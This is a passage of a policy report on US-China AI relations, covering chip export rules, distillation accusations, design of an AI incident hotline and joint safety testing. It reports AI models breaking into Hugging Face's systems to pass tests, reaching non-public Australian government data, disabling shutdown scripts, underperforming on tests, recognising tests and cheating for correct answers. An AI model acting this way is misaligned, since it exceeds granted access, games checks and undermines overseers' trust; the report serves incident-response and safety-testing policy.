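For years, American export controls on AI chips focused on where the chips went. A company in China could not buy the most advanced chips, but it could rent them remotely in another country's data centre to train a model.

On 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a 132-page rule to close that gap. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes its main provisions:

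- It adds restrictions on supplying advanced chips to overseas data centres in countries under US arms embargoes, a list of more than 20 that includes China.
- Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from those countries.
- Sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because Commerce sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will pass the chips on.
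- Companies with sales pending or under way have 90 days to get the new licences, which contain fewer exemptions for chip designers abroad.

Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, is the most advanced chip that can be sold directly to China. Bessent said on 20 November that this was still the limit for licensed sales, and that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

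If he is right about the orders, offering more H200s would be a weak incentive. Chinese companies would presumably value better chips or rented computing power more, and Washington has just restricted such rentals. A Chinese delegation that wants relief will therefore ask for something the US government regards as a serious security risk.

The Treasury's role in the rule makes it harder to keep the two subjects apart. The Bureau described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so Bessent's department helped write the chip restrictions and also leads the AI dialogue. Chinese officials have little reason to believe that the two policies are unconnected when Bessent is responsible for both.

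### The accusation of distillation

The second obstacle is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to its scale and to how the companies got access.

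The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around American developers' regional blocks and terms of use. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

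Two Chinese ministries responded the next day. Mao, at the foreign ministry, said she had not read the reports, credited China's progress to self-reliance and called for more cooperation. The commerce ministry was harsher, calling the accusations groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The commerce ministry had said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models.

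Given the public evidence, both sides have something to explain. The agencies published no account records or traffic data, and some of their dates cannot be right. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have merged separate campaigns into one list, but the error gives Beijing an easy rebuttal.

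However, Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar accusations, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). Both can see the traffic on their own systems, although they also compete with the firms they accuse. The commerce ministry's point that everyone distils does not address the charge that Chinese companies evaded access restrictions to do it.

The quarrel makes safety talks harder. The accused companies make most of the Chinese models that Washington worries about. If the United States sanctioned these companies, as Bessent suggested over the summer, their engineers would be hard to consult. The agencies also advised American developers to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. A Chinese safety researcher who sends thousands of automated questions to an American model could be mistaken for a distiller and receive degraded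 answers. Before the two sides compare test results, they will need accounts that the developer has agreed to treat as research accounts.

### Linking safety to trade, or keeping it separate

Negotiators could trade cooperation on AI safety for relief from tariffs or chip restrictions, or they could discuss safety in separate meetings and leave chips to trade officials.

The case for linkage is that it gives a reluctant government a reason to agree. The trade truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan in October 2025 is a recent precedent. Trump halved a 20% tariff he had imposed over fentanyl, and China promised to restrict exports of chemicals used to make the drug. The two governments might similarly exchange a tariff cut for a promise on AI safety.

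Chips are much less suited to this kind of bargain than tariffs. If China stops restricting the chemicals, Washington can restore the tariff, but it cannot recall advanced chips once a Chinese company has installed them, so China could keep the chips and later abandon the safety promise. American officials would also struggle to defend such a trade at home, where many politicians see the chip controls as essential to keeping the lead in AI.

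Linkage also makes safety work vulnerable to other disputes. The tariff truce now runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng. If the two governments fail to extend it again, the AI talks they have placed inside the trade consultations could lapse with it.

Advocates of separation point out that each country benefits from preventing an AI accident, however the chip dispute turns out. Officials who meet only to compare safety methods have no concessions to bargain over, and they can keep meeting while the trade negotiators argue. But Beijing may not accept this arrangement. In September 2021, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the American climate envoy, John Kerry, that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis in a relationship that was otherwise a desert.

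#### What earlier suspensions show

Beijing acted on that view after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. China's foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on five other subjects, including climate change and illegal drugs. None of these talks was about Taiwan. Climate talks resumed that November, after Biden and Xi met in Bali, and the military talks resumed a year later. In July 2024, Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan.

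Washington has also interrupted contact over an unrelated dispute. In February 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States.

Disputes elsewhere in the relationship could therefore halt talks even on a separate and clearly useful subject. Tying those talks to chips would not have protected them either, since most of these suspensions were over Taiwan. Beijing seems to have picked talks that Washington wanted, so American officials who advertise how much they need a safety dialogue may make it a target. But Beijing left trade talks off its list in August 2022, perhaps because it had more to lose there. That is a reason to keep AI on the schedule of trade meetings, even if the two sides do not bargain over it.

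The 2026 talks have continued despite some provocation. The New York session went ahead 12 days after the distillation advisory. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same day that the new chip rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). A technical session may be easier to cancel than a summit, though.

On balance, the two governments should hold the AI sessions alongside the trade talks but keep them out of the trade bargaining. A delegate who raises the dispute over chips in a safety meeting could be told which trade official will take up the complaint, and when.

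Xiao also asks for no new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a session. Washington is unlikely to delay a rule it considers urgent for the sake of the dialogue, but it often controls the timing. The Commerce Department issued the November rule without the usual notice and comment, so the government could have chosen a different week.

### A test for agenda items

George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that the two governments might begin with something relatively easy, to show results and build trust. He was thinking of farm trade, but officials can apply the same idea to AI by asking three questions about each proposal. Does it address a harm that would affect both countries? Can the two sides discuss it without revealing many secrets? Could they show a result within a few months?

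| Proposal | Shared harm? | Few secrets needed? | Result within months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share signs of criminal groups that use AI in cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, if each side leaves out its own weaknesses | Yes: warnings that defenders can use |
| Agree on types of infrastructure that AI-enabled attacks must spare | Yes | Yes, for categories; no, for named systems | Possibly: a published list |
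| Compare ways of containing a model during tests | Yes | Yes, for methods; no, for unreleased models | Yes: a joint technical note |
| Explain each side's checks before release | Yes | Only if Washington describes its secret framework | Yes: a side-by-side description |
| Compare tests for help with biological weapons | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Stop publishing the weights of advanced models | Disputed | Yes | No |
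| Relax chip controls in return for safety promises | No: the dispute is over advantage | Partly | Uncertain |

The test favours small steps, so it is a poor guide to which risks matter most. Biological misuse fails the test because the details are dangerous to share, yet it could kill far more people than an ordinary cyberattack. Officials could still put DNA screening on an early agenda and add model evaluations once they have a safe way to compare them.

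## Setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents

The incident channel is the most practical step on AI the two governments have agreed to, but they have published almost nothing about how it will work. The September announcements did not define "incident". On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

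A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, what either side must report, or what the recipient should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent spoke of swift notice but gave no time limit. Press accounts of the Shenzhen summit two days later mention no rules for the channel either.

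*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats the channel as a confidence-building measure. It would not slow either country's AI development, and it has no enforcement or verification. That makes it easy to accept, but also lets either government leave a call unanswered without breaking any rule.

### How an accident could look like an attack

Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to notify each other of an incident and no common understanding of how to respond. EconoTimes reported that either country could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

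The July intrusion into Hugging Face's systems shows how this could happen. The two OpenAI models responsible, one of them unreleased, were looking for information that would help them pass tests OpenAI had set them, according to Sherman's (2026) *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It learned who was responsible only when OpenAI came forward, as Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* points out, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, the week after the break-in.

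The two companies then investigated together. That would have been much harder if one had been Chinese and the other American, whichever was the victim. Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit research group EleutherAI, told the Washington Post that if the model had been Chinese, people would have considered the break-in "an act of cyberwarfare".

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model reached non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia is a close American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack, but China's health ministry might have suspected one if it had seen the same traffic on its own systems.

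The most dangerous incidents involve military systems. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes AI agents breaking into a rival's critical infrastructure, or into military networks that also carry nuclear command and warning messages. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests that Washington might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. No publicly known incident in 2026 came close to this, but the possibility is a good reason to staff both ends of the channel around the clock.

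### What a notice is worth

A government that receives a notice still has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI agent under test in one country breaks into a network in the other, and the victim's government thinks there is a 70% chance the intrusion was deliberate. The country responsible sends a notice calling the intrusion an accident after 80% of real accidents and, falsely, after 20% of attacks.

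Of 100 such intrusions, 70 would be attacks and 30 would be accidents. The victim would receive honest notices for 24 of the accidents (80%) and false notices for 14 of the attacks (20%), or 38 notices in all. The chance that an intrusion with a notice was an attack is therefore 14 in 38, or about 37%. If the victim's government would retaliate only when it thought an attack more likely than not, it would not retaliate after receiving a notice.

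The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Accidents followed by a notice | Attacks followed by a notice | Chance of attack after a notice | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 80% | 20% | 37% | 90% |
| Attackers send notices as often as others do | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| The government hears of only half its accidents in time | 40% | 20% | 54% | 76% |
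| Notices contain details that attackers rarely give | 80% | 5% | 13% | 92% |

If attackers send notices as often as everyone else, the victim learns nothing from one and stays at 70%. A channel is useful only if lying on it has consequences for the liar. A government that sends a false notice admits that the intrusion came from its country, and if the victim later proves that the intrusion was deliberate, nobody will believe its next notice. Those consequences may deter a government that expects to use the channel for years. They would probably not deter one that was about to launch a major attack and wanted to gain a few hours, so officials should trust notices less as the stakes rise.

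In the basic case, a victim that receives no notice becomes 90% sure it was attacked, because it expected to be notified of most accidents. So a government that joins the channel and then fails to detect its own accident comes under more suspicion than it would have without a channel.

The third row resembles Washington's current situation. The US government does not require developers to report such accidents to it, and some of this year's intrusions came to light only because companies reported themselves, according to Al-Sayed. If the government hears about only half of the accidents in time, a notice lowers the victim's estimate to 54%, which is still too high to prevent retaliation in this example.

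### What earlier channels teach

#### The 1963 hotline

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, when diplomatic messages had moved far too slowly. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled giving his messages to a telegraph courier and hoping the young man would not stop to chat on the way (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). The American working paper that led to the hotline dealt with war caused by accident, miscalculation or failed communication (Miller, 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). Leaders later used the line during the Six Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

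The 1963 hotline agreement gave US and Soviet leaders a way to talk but did not specify what they had to report. The two governments added reporting requirements in the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, which covered nuclear accidents and warnings of planned missile launches. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed on the line but left the list of reportable events for later, and eight years would be a long time to wait for that list.

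Ruhl would model an AI agreement on the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, and suggests that it could also cover notices of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. Those notices would reveal commercial and military plans, so the two sides would do better to start by reporting accidents.

#### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open two offices that exchange standard messages about arms control treaties at any hour. Most of the messages are routine, so the staff know the forms and the equipment before they need them in a crisis. Al-Sayed thinks short, formatted messages could also push governments to work out technical and organisational questions they have so far avoided.

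She also thinks the comparison is limited, because a government knows when it moves its own missiles but may not know what frontier models run by private companies have done. She concludes that the nuclear approach is pointless for AI unless states also regulate the companies.

#### The maritime agreement

Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, American and Chinese officers meet to discuss how their ships and aircraft can operate safely near each other. They can review an unsafe encounter afterwards and try to prevent another, but the meetings are not meant for handling emergencies. Beijing cancelled them, along with other military talks, in August 2022, and they did not resume until 2024.

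#### The call China declined

In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry declined the call, so the line between the two sides went unused. Beijing had already said that the balloon was a civilian research craft blown off course, but it had no evidence that Washington would accept, and Washington did not believe it.

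Beijing also did not answer calls on the leaders' hotline after the American bombing of its Belgrade embassy in 1999 or after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in 2001, according to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They add that the defence telephone line requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call.

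The defence line appears to have worked at least once. In 2020, when China's military feared a surprise American attack, General Mark Milley reportedly used it to promise his counterpart that he would call before any attack.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes the silences to how the Chinese system works. In an article quoted by Baptista and Chen (2026) in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, she wrote that nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. If she is right, a faster line will not help much unless the Chinese leadership authorises certain replies in advance.

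### What counts as an incident

Elmgren and Koh propose defining an incident narrowly, as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and so endangers people or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, and leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels.

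Sheehan suggests a different test in remarks reported by China Daily. He hopes the two sides will find a way to talk about fast-moving AI incidents that cross or might cross borders. The table applies both tests to real and possible cases.

| Case | Urgent danger to people or property? | Crosses the US-China border? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | No | No |
| An OpenAI model enters an Australian government service | No | No, but it crosses another border |
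| An American agent under test enters a Chinese hospital's network and damages nothing | Probably not | Yes |
| Criminals steal a frontier model and spread copies | Yes | Probably |
| An AI-written report leads one military to prepare to board the other country's ship | Nearly | Yes, through a human decision |

Under the narrow definition, the American government would owe no notice in the hospital case because the agent has damaged nothing, but Chinese officials would see an unexplained American intrusion into a hospital. The risk of a misreading depends on what the victim can see, not on how much damage the agent has done. The rules should therefore require an urgent notice whenever an AI system acting outside its operator's authority has reached, or may soon reach, a network in the other country.

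In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), which summarises a CNN investigation. People had asked for the report and acted on it, so no AI system had escaped human control.

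Washington seems very unlikely to send a notice about such a mistake, because doing so would reveal what it was watching and how. So the civilian channel should probably exclude errors in either military's decision-making. But once forces have started to move, the two militaries need to talk, and the memorandum on crisis communication they have promised to conclude could explicitly cover AI errors.

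Bessent spoke of each government reporting incidents involving "its" models, but that rule would work poorly for open-weight models. If a criminal in the United States used a Chinese model to attack a bank in Shanghai, Beijing could not report what was happening on American computers. It would be simpler to make the country where the model is running responsible for reporting the incident, whoever built the model.

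### Who sends and receives notices

The economic officials who lead the dialogue have no office that watches for AI incidents at night. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end of the channel with technical help from CAISI. The State Department already operates the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, so it has the equipment and experience. The new AI office could copy the centre's management structure, with a State Department director and a deputy from CAISI instead of the military.

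For China, they suggest that the foreign ministry and the CAC host the channel together, or that the CAC be the lead host, which would connect the channel directly to technical experts. The CAC is both a party body and a state agency, and they would have it take part as a state agency. The foreign ministry also has some claim to the job because AI is already a formal responsibility of its arms control department, Baptista and Chen report.

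CAISI is the weak point in this plan because it is a tiny division with no permanent leader and cannot staff a desk day and night. It should supply experts on call and leave the desk to the State Department. For ordinary cyberattacks carried out with AI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would be the better partner.

Experts also disagree over whether the line should be civilian or military. Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run it because political disputes tend to interrupt military contacts first. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline because two automated cyber defences could escalate a conflict faster than people could step in. The two proposals address different dangers, and the governments could adopt both if the staff of each line had to pass on messages that belonged on the other.

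Each desk will know only what companies tell it. Elmgren and Koh admit that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start building the channel now because it will take time and the risks are growing. Al-Sayed is right that such a channel would miss many accidents. It would still be useful, as the invented example above suggests, because a notice lowers the estimate from 70% to 54%. Washington could quickly make the channel more useful by adding a reporting clause to the voluntary testing agreements CAISI already has with the leading laboratories.

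### What a notice contains

For comparison, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to tell authorities about an incident's timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events and the model's part in it, the corrective action, and their analysis of the root cause.

A company can seldom provide all of that on the first day. An urgent notice between governments needs much less:

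- when the incident began and whether it is still going on;
- which networks in the other country the system has reached, as far as the sender knows;
- whether the sender considers it accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, the three descriptions Jiang proposes;
- technical signs, such as network addresses, by which the victim can recognise the system's traffic;
- what the sender is doing to stop it, and the name of an engineer the victim can call.

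The technical signs deserve the most attention. The victim can check them against its own records within minutes, and an attacker would not want to share them because they would help the victim remove the attacker from its systems. These signs account for the difference between 37% and 13% in the table of invented figures.

Officials could base the form on existing work. Elmgren and Koh point to the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, the public AI Incident Database and a classification of AI harms from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They would limit the channel to technical facts and exclude accusations and intelligence. Notices also need not describe how a model works or how well it scored on tests, so companies should find them easier to accept.

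### How fast

Under the European code, companies have two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on its severity. They must send updates every four weeks until they resolve it, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Even two days would be too long in a crisis. The experts Baptista and Chen interviewed warn that a government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. No company could investigate an accident that fast, so the first message has to go out before anyone understands what happened.

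The two governments could aim to send a short first notice within a few hours of learning about an incident, even if they can report only that something has gone wrong and an investigation has begun. The European schedule would suit the follow-up. The time limit should run from when the government learns of the incident, since a limit that ran from the incident itself would punish honest officials for a company's delay. Each government would then need to set a shorter limit for companies to report incidents to it.

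In a voluntary channel, all these limits would only be targets, but they would still help because each side could see how often the other met them.

### Confidentiality

Companies and officials will withhold information if they expect a notice to hurt them. After the state investigations into OpenAI, a developer's lawyers might well advise it not to tell a foreign government anything. Washington might also use a Chinese notice to justify sanctions, and Beijing might publish an American one to embarrass the White House.

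The governments could agree on a few rules to reduce these fears. The recipient would use a notice only to contain the incident and protect possible victims. It could pass the technical signs of the intrusion to a hospital or bank without saying where they came from. Neither side would publish the other's notice without permission or treat it as an admission of guilt. Both governments run cyber operations and could exploit an unpatched software flaw, so a notice should also leave out any such flaw unless the victim needs to know about it to stop the intrusion.

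Al-Sayed fears that a confidential channel between states would draw attention away from corporate accountability and hide safety failures for which developers are responsible. To prevent this, only the message itself should be confidential. A company that had to report an accident to regulators, customers or the public under domestic law would still have to do so, even if its government had also told Beijing.

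### The reply

None of the announcements mentions a reply, although past US-China channels have failed mostly at the reply stage. The solution is to split the reply into parts that need different levels of permission.

A duty officer could confirm receipt within minutes. The confirmation would contain no opinion about the incident, so the Chinese leadership could approve it once, when the channel opens. Technical staff could answer later with what they had seen on their own networks and whether the intrusion had stopped. Political leaders could take as long as they liked to decide on any further response, such as a protest or a demand for compensation. If no confirmation arrived within an hour, the sender would try the embassy.

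The channel should also carry questions. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion before it knew whose models were responsible, and a victim in another country would be in the same position. Its government needs a way to ask whether the models came from the other side. The other government would then call its laboratories, and might uncover accidents that no company had yet reported. Public descriptions of the channel cover only alerts from one side to the other.

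A government that is attacked could agree to use the channel before it publicly blames the other government. It can't be expected to promise restraint, since no government will give up its right to respond to an attack. Even the more limited promise would sometimes be hard to keep, because news of a large intrusion leaks quickly.

### Regular drills

Operators on the Washington-Moscow hotline sent each other test messages every hour. Elmgren and Koh likewise want regular exchanges outside emergencies, so that staff on both sides stay in practice.

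A weekly test message would show whether anyone was monitoring the channel. Twice a year, the two sides could run an exercise with an invented incident, in which one side sent a notice and the other had to find the matching traffic in a set of practice records. This would also reveal translation problems. The two governments already use different names for AI, and an engineer who has to guess what "contained" means will lose time.

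Drills would also give outsiders a rare way to judge whether the channel works before a real emergency, if the governments published the share of test messages answered on time. Beijing might stop the drills during a political dispute, as it has stopped other contacts, but Washington would at least know that the channel was down.

### Two ways to begin

The fullest plan comes from Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, which IAPS published in 2026. They propose a standing body with four functions:

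1. It would develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents.
2. It would exchange routine information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules.
3. It would set the procedures for notifying the other side of an incident.
4. It would hold consultations after an incident and review what had happened.

A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee several subgroups that include technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists from both the military and civilian sides. The two governments would introduce the arrangement in phases. Godek and Elmgren model it on the maritime agreement, and they would adapt that agreement and the existing defence lines to handle military AI in physical systems such as drones and ships. Drawing on past US-China dialogues, they argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope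 is narrow and both sides gain something practical.

Only the third function appears in the September agreement. The fourth may matter just as much, because the victim would learn from a review whether a notice had been honest. If nobody checks, the sender faces no penalty for a false notice, and notices gradually lose their value.

The plan's drawback is its size, since a body with military and civilian subgroups would add to the workload of Bessent's small team. The maritime agreement is also an imperfect precedent, as Beijing suspended it when relations worsened. Elmgren and Koh expect less trouble if both governments feel equally exposed to AI accidents, because neither could then demand concessions for taking part. They see signs of this in Washington's alarm over Mythos and in China's 2025 national emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

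Kyle Chan's "selective sharing" would start much smaller. The two sides could begin with cases already in the news, without first negotiating detailed rules on what each must disclose. "We can start with kind of this piecemeal solution," he said at the October event that China Daily covered.

Discussing incidents already in the news could start at the next meeting and would require little of Chinese officials who need permission to speak. But each government could choose incidents that embarrassed the other and leave out its own. Officials also wouldn't get practice in sending urgent warnings in the middle of the night.

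The two approaches can be combined if officials set up the emergency line without waiting for either. A duty desk, a one-page form and a standing order to confirm receipt would take far less negotiation than a full set of definitions, and a rough working definition would be enough to start. The two sides could then use Chan's method to find cases for testing and improving that definition. The Hugging Face intrusion would be a good first case, because much of it is already public and the victim used a Chinese model to defend itself. Officials could go through it hour by hour and mark when each of them would have wanted a call.

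## Joint work on safety testing and technical standards

The incident channel is for accidents that have already begun. Regulators can also cooperate earlier, while a developer is still testing a model, and they need no treaty to do so. From the least sensitive step to the most, they could:

1. agree on what their terms mean;
2. compare the rules and guidance each country has published;
3. share methods of testing;
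4. test the same open-weight model separately and compare results;
5. accept each other's results without repeating the tests.

### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, assessed the risks to a country of working with a rival on technical AI safety. They cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Washington had its own reasons to fear an accidental explosion, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

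The group looked for four dangers. Joint work might advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, or help the rival more than the country that shares. It might expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid that testers use to study cyberattacks. A rival might use its access for sabotage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | What it covers | Main danger | Judgement |
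|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Ways to confirm a claim about a model or data centre | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a rival hides a backdoor | Less challenging |
| Protocols | Written procedures, including definitions of incidents | Countries bend standards towards their own interests | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers and software for safety research | A rival uses them to build stronger models | More challenging |
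| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do and how it behaves | Some test techniques also improve the model; some tests require secrets | More challenging |

Protocols are well suited to joint work because they consist mostly of what both sides already know. Verification research usually confirms claims a developer has already made, whereas an evaluation can reveal abilities nobody knew about.

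The group compared dangers but did not try to measure benefits, so a riskier area could still be more valuable. All 22 researchers worked at Western institutions, and a Chinese team might have had different concerns. The four categories are also broad. Within the "more challenging" areas, the group considered general software for running tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, fairly safe to share. Officials would do better to check each proposal against the four dangers than to rule out testing because of its ranking.

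### Why safety knowledge can also raise capability

Some safety techniques also make models more useful. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers they prefer.

Testing creates a similar problem. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to draw out its full abilities, and the techniques they use can also make models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks. Some developers now build this into their models' standing instructions. A graded test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress.

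Other safety knowledge, such as how to build a sandbox, has little of this effect. A rival who reads research on how well a monitoring system catches bad behaviour learns about the monitor, and checking whether test questions leaked into training data only makes scores more accurate.

Even these methods are open to the objection that they can speed up deployment, because a company that can reliably contain its agents may be willing to release stronger ones sooner. Faster deployment matters commercially, but a rival running dangerous agents in a weak sandbox is a greater worry.

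### Agreeing on terms

American officials already have a definition they could bring to joint work with China on standards. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that break limits set by their operator. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it.

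The July intrusion into Hugging Face fits this definition if nobody told OpenAI's models to break in. If a criminal orders GLM-5.3 to attack a bank, the attack doesn't fit, because the model is following instructions. The incident channel may need to cover both kinds of incident, in which case officials would need a second term for misuse.

TC260's framework describes many of the same behaviours, including agents that take permissions without authorisation or disable a shutdown script. A bilingual list could put each behaviour beside the American definition. Some would be hard to classify. If a model deliberately does badly on a test, for example, officials would have to decide whether the poor score is a "significant action".

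Joint work could also draw its terminology from NIST's (2026) draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, which emphasizes agents. NIST released the draft on 9 November and asked for comments by 18 December.

Exchanging definitions discloses almost nothing, because they are already public. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* warns that an agreement means little if the two countries define its terms differently, and notes that Xi has called for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American engineer might take the phrase to refer to a model's actions, while a Chinese regulator might also mean its political content. The two sides should therefore agree on a few examples of what each shared term covers and a few of what it does not.

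### Comparing published rules: biological misuse

The next step is to match each requirement in one country's documents with the closest one in the other's. Sheehan thinks American officials could learn from how China registers and tests models and keeps updating its standards, without copying its controls on speech.

Testing models for biological misuse before release makes a good trial for joint work. On the American side, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which gives CAISI's new name and mandate, lists biosecurity among the risks the centre should test for. On 24 November, NIST also opened for comment a draft on evaluating uplift, the extra ability a person gains by using a model (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

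China's TC260 warned in the 2024 and 2025 versions of its framework that AI could help non-experts make biological weapons. It also published security requirements for generative AI services in 2024, under which a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. But the questions required for this test cover political and discriminatory content rather than biology.

| Part of the requirement | United States | China | Possible joint version |
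|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Biological weapons | Biological weapons made by non-experts | Help for a non-expert making a biological weapon |
| Who tests | CAISI, if the developer agrees | The provider, before a public launch | The developer or a government tester |
| Measure | Uplift | Share of questions refused | Both |
| Pass mark | None published | 95% refusal, for other subjects | Each country sets its own |
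| Who learns the result | The developer and the US government | The provider and the CAC | The other government learns only that a test took place, and by what method |

The joint version needs both measures because a high refusal rate can make a model look safer than it is. If a model refuses a dangerous question 95% of the time, independently on each attempt, a user who asks 20 times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one answer.

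Uplift measures how much a model's answers help people complete a dangerous task, compared with a search engine alone. In a hypothetical trial, 50 novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task with the model's help, and another 50 attempt it with only a search engine. If 20 succeed in the first group and 10 in the second, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Testers should run the trial with the model's safeguards switched off as well as on, because safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove.

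The mapping uses published texts and reveals no pathogen or laboratory method, but it would show both governments where neither country requires a test. Officials should keep the test questions out of the exchange and repeat the mapping every year, since TC260 revises its framework annually. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Sheehan said that misuse and loss of control both became more prominent between the 2024 and 2025 versions.

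### Sharing methods for loss-of-control tests

Sheehan's October suggestions covered tests for loss of control, models that recognize when they are being tested, and sandboxes. He said in remarks reported by China Daily that the best near-term result may be something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition.

A test for loss of control can give an agent an ordinary task with an obstacle, such as a file it has no permission to open, and leave a colleague's password nearby. Testers record whether the agent stops and asks or uses the password. The two sides could exchange the scenario's design and scoring rules, but they should hold back transcripts from unreleased models.

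Models that recognise tests need a different method. Testers can write two versions of the same task, one that is obviously a test and one that looks like everyday work. If a model broke the rules in 2% of the obvious tests and 12% of the disguised ones, the first figure would badly understate the danger. Testers have to keep the disguised version private, because if they published it, a developer might accidentally include it in training data and the next model could learn to recognise it. Regulators can still share the method and the difference between the two results.

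Models can also cheat to get correct answers. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found both cheating and violations of instructions in its tests. A score alone can therefore be misleading, so a shared testing method should require testers to check how the model reached its answers.

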